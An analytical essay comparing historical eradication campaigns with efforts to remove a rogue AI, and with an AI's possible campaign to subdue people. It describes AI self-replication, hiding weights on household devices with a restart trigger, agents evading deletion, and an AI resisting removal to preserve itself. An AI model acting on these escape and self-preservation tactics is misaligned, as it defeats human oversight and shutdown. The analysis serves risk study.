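People tend to draw three short arguments from the eradication record: humans eradicated smallpox, so they could eradicate a rogue AI; humans can't get rid of rats, so an AI could not subdue humans; and software copies more easily than any germ, so a rogue AI is permanent once it is loose. Each argument depends mostly on a premise it leaves unstated.

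### From smallpox to rogue AI

Written out in full, the smallpox argument runs as follows.

1. People permanently removed smallpox from the whole world.
2. A rogue AI shares the features that allowed them to do it.
3. Therefore people could permanently remove a rogue AI.

The argument depends on the claim about shared features, which is mostly false. Smallpox had no animal host, caused a visible rash and left survivors immune. A rogue AI might leave stored copies behind, run without visible signs, and retake a machine that someone had cleaned without fixing the flaw that let it in.

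Smallpox also could not anticipate the vaccinators, and no virus or rat has worked out a campaign's next step and prepared for it. AI agents have already done so, though only in a very small clean-up. *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (极客公园, 2026) retells a Reuters report about a German-language wiki for programmers, where two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI's agents had been using the site as a message board. In June 2026 its administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. The agents made backup pages, and one left a note saying that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical and directing readers to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents were protecting their notes, not copies of themselves, and an administrator could have defeated the trick by deleting everything at once.

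The smallpox argument is more convincing for an AI that people catch early. Bomford and O'Brien cite a campaign that removed an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats from Scotland, while campaigns failed in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread. The species was the same, so its breeding rate can't explain the difference. They also applied their six conditions for eradication to feral goats across mainland Australia. One condition was clearly not met, three were probably not met and two were uncertain, although hunters had cleared goats from several islands.

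An AI that had just escaped to a few known servers would be more like the Scottish muskrats. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that this kind of escape was the realistic danger in early 2026. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, so the muskrat comparison may not hold for long.

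### From rats to people

The rat argument needs more steps.

1. People have tried to get rid of rats and failed.
2. An AI would find people at least as hard to get rid of as people find rats.
3. A campaigner that can't get rid of a population can't subdue it.
4. Therefore an AI could not subdue people.

People have rarely tried to get rid of rats everywhere. Most cities pay for enough control to keep complaints down. Where managers have aimed to remove every rat, mostly on islands, they have usually succeeded. *Quantitative decision support for eradication*, a New Zealand primer, reports that new methods are extending eradication to larger islands and parts of the mainland. New Zealand aims to clear rats from the whole country by 2050. That effort may fail, but the survival of rats in cities is poor evidence of what a determined campaigner could do.

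If anything, the comparison with rats understates how hard people would be to subdue. Unlike rats, people in one city can warn those in another about a new poison, and they can agree on a plan.

The argument assumes that subduing a population requires removing it, which is false. People subdued horses and cattle while breeding more of them. Even wild rats have no say in how people run a city. An AI that kept people out of the places that mattered to it and stopped them from interfering with its decisions would have subdued them, even with eight billion still alive.

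A more careful version of the argument is that an AI would struggle to cause human extinction. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. The participant thought the most common argument there against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is incredibly difficult. Forecasters pointed to people in remote and harsh places, whom an AI might not go out of its way to attack. The RAND team whose work Scientific American published also found extinction very hard to cause, though not impossible. This is good reason to expect survivors. But if an AI left distant islanders alone because they could do nothing to stop it, their survival would not mean that the AI had been defeated.

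Humans might still be able to resist an AI. The evidence on this has to come from cases where someone tried to rule people, such as insurgencies and conquests, and it is mixed.

### From easy copying to permanence

Software copies faster and more exactly than any germ, but the argument from copying also rests on the assumption that no campaign could remove a population that copies so easily. Police removed Emotet by remote command, while Conficker lingered for years. Both copied easily, so ease of copying did not decide the outcome.

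Three published versions of this argument are more careful and depend more on the lack of a central switch or authority than on the speed of copying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that autonomous replication "could enable permanent loss of human control", because shutting down particular servers would no longer work. Air and colleagues worry about the lack of a single off switch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations whose systems the agents use.

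Governments could partly fix the lack of an authority, but the technical problem is harder. Air and colleagues note that replication leaves signs, including large file transfers and unusual processor activity, but in their tests the agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently. Large transfers are also routine wherever people work on AI models. In some runs, without any suggestion from the researchers, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine it was on. Rogue agents can therefore replace lost copies from a public model library even if investigators watch every infected machine.

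"Permanent" could also mean two things. A stored copy of an open-weight model is probably permanent, because nobody can search every disk. A population of running copies is permanent only if it keeps finding new machines as fast as it loses old ones. In 2025 *The AI Risk Spectrum* listed three abilities that models still lacked: passing identity checks, setting up deployments that last, and getting past realistic security. Those gaps are closing. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*, reports Anthropic's warning that worms able to take over home networks may be only months away. The argument could hold for some future AI, but not just because AI is easy to copy.

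### The checklist for two kinds of AI

Whether the record favours humans or the AI depends on the kind of AI. The table applies the merged checklist to two imagined systems. One is a weak replicator that spreads only through poorly secured machines and plans little. The other is a capable system with copies that work together and human helpers, some paid and some persuaded. When the AI is the campaigner, the target in the table is organised resistance.

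| Condition | Humans against a weak replicator | Humans against a capable system | A weak replicator against humans | A capable system against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal outpaces recovery, down to the last few | At first, but probably not near the end | Only if people act early | No | Possibly, if it can cut off supplies |
| 2. Some method reaches every member | Nearly every running copy | No, because helpers hide some | No | No, but perhaps most organisers |
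| 3. No reservoir or immigration | No | No | No | No |
| 4. The campaigner can detect the last members | Partly | No | No | Partly, through phones and payments |
| 5. Finishing is a better bargain than control | Probably not | Yes, if one survivor could do great harm | Does not arise | Not while it needs people |
| 6. Support lasts to the end | Doubtful, because the harm is small | Doubtful, because helpers oppose it | Unlikely, because its copies barely cooperate | Probably, if its copies keep the same aims |
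| 7. The target does not plan | Largely true | False | False | False |

The condition about reservoirs is the only one that fails in every column. Copies of a rogue AI can remain on disks, and any living person might join a resistance. Bomford and O'Brien hold that failing one essential condition is enough to defeat an eradication attempt, so by their standard neither side could expect to complete its campaign in any of the four cases.

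As the AI becomes more capable, humans lose most of their advantages. They can no longer reach nearly every running copy or rely on surviving copies to reveal themselves, and the AI starts to plan. But humans also gain a reason to finish the eradication. They come closest to being able to eradicate the least capable AI, which is also the one they could most safely leave alone.

The entries for the AI's own campaign change even more with its capability. A weak replicator has no realistic way to subdue anyone, however many cameras and routers it infects. A capable system could not reach everyone, but it might not need to if it could find the people who organise resistance and cut them off from money and communications.

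So the record favours humans against a weak replicator, provided they accept control as success. It favours the AI when a capable system has already spread, mainly because control is much easier than eradication and the AI, unlike the humans, can settle for control. The second judgement is less secure because nobody has observed such a system, and the table assumes it has coordination, loyal copies and willing helpers without explaining how it would get them.

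The two imagined systems also leave out stages in between. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI by how capable it is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. He describes a narrow window in which a highly capable system has just escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines. During that window, humans would have as strong a reason to finish eradicating it as they would with the capable imagined system, and they could reach it almost as easily as the weak replicator. He also describes a swarm of modestly capable agents that is hard to eradicate because it is everywhere. Such a swarm might survive for decades without coming close to ruling anyone.

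### Which side has to finish

Suppose each campaign succeeds against 99.9 per cent of its targets. If humans began with 100,000 rogue copies, 100 would remain. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of starting a new outbreak within a year, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. If an AI kept 99.9 per cent of the world's people from resisting, about eight million would still oppose it. They would be an enormous rebellion if they could act together, but might be only a nuisance if they were scattered and unable to talk to one another.

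The difference between the two sides is smaller than this example suggests, because humans don't always have to complete an eradication either. People can live with leftover malware such as Conficker because it does little and doesn't get cleverer. A leftover AI would also be tolerable if it could neither do serious harm nor regain its numbers. Humans could also aim to disrupt coordination among the copies without finding every one. If Crawley and Tanaka are right about the population threshold, scattered groups of cooperating agents might then dwindle on their own.

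Gruetzemacher describes a leftover that would be much harder to live with. A rogue AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small ordinary program that reads the news and restarts the AI when the news suggests that governments are relaxing their emergency measures. The AI would run slowly at first, but it could use what it had learned from its earlier defeat. A quiet year would therefore be almost no evidence that the AI was gone. He thinks that replacing the world's network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that people would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human existence.

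An AI that settled for control would have to keep ruling the people it left alive. If resistance had a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it each year, the AI would have a 63 per cent chance of losing power within a century. It might reduce that risk by making people dependent on it, or by taking over work that only people can do now. But once it no longer needed people, it would also lose the main reason in the table for preferring control. Control may therefore be only the first stage of its campaign.

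An AI could also have a narrower goal than ruling. If its only goal were to keep running, it might need to stop a few hundred investigators rather than all of humanity. Nearly everyone could then live as before, and many people might see no reason to resist.

### A worldwide shutdown that failed in a game

The difference in aims decided the outcome of a tabletop exercise in Washington, D.C., in which players acted out a crisis based on AI 2027, a fictional account of rapid AI progress. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. One player said that the AI had obviously gone rogue and that the players agreed to shut down AI internationally, even unplugging the servers.

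The shutdown took a few months. By then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the hidden AI to regain power by manipulating people, hacking, or using some method they had not thought of. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

This is weak evidence that a hidden AI would win. The game stopped before the AI had recovered, so the players only predicted its victory. People who attend such exercises are probably more worried about AI than most, and a single game can't show how often the same choices would lead to the same result. The players also seem to have assumed that a few computers would be enough for the AI to recover. A very capable model might run slowly on them, if it ran at all, and it would find few other computers to break into if the world had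 unplugged its servers.

Great intelligence does not remove every limit either. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that computation, information theory and physics would still constrain a superintelligence, contrary to the common assumption that it would be almost omnipotent. Gruetzemacher builds on their work, arguing that defences based on such limits could leave an AI with only riskier methods, such as persuading people, which may fail or expose the AI.

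RAND had the advantage of running its exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI four times, as Smith and colleagues describe. The exercise could show where officials would disagree, but not whether their response would work, because they had no real AI opponent.

The Washington game is more useful for the mistakes it exposed than for its ending. A shutdown that takes months gives the target months to hide, whether or not it is clever. Turning off every AI also deprives the campaigners of tools they may need for the search, but people might lose control of any AIs they keep running too.

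### When both sides are campaigner and target

In the game, the players tried to remove the AI while it looked for ways to gain power over them. The two campaigns could easily happen at once, making each side both campaigner and target. No biological case resembles this. Malaria could kill the workers who sprayed houses with DDT, but it did not single them out for doing so.

A campaign to remove rogue AI might even provoke an AI campaign to subdue humans. An AI with no interest in ruling people might turn against them because they were about to delete it. Gruetzemacher thinks a system that knows it will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

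Fighting both campaigns at once changes the arithmetic of removal. Suppose a rogue population doubles every three days and people can remove 30 per cent of it a day, well above the 21 per cent needed to stop it growing. Suppose also that every 1,000 copies lower the daily removal rate by one percentage point by attacking investigators' computers or spreading false leads. With these invented numbers, whether people can remove the population depends on how large it already is.

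| Rogue copies | Removed each day | Change in population each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 27% | Falls by 8% |
| 9,400 | 21% | Stays level |
| 15,000 | 15% | Grows by 7% |

Below about 9,400 copies, each removal makes the next one easier, because fewer copies are left to interfere. Above that threshold, the campaign falls further behind every day. A population of 8,000 would shrink if people began removing it immediately, but if they waited one day, it would reach about 10,100 and keep growing despite the removals. If investigators protected themselves well enough that 1,000 copies lowered the removal rate by only half a percentage point, the threshold would double to nearly 19,000.

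People and the AI also depend on much of the same equipment. Cutting off the internet would hamper the AI, but people would lose their easiest way to organise a search. Gruetzemacher warns that losing electricity could endanger billions of people. An AI that attacked the power grid to weaken people would risk shutting down the machines it ran on, unless it had first secured its own supply. People can survive a power cut for longer than a running program can, though a stored copy of the program can last longer than either.
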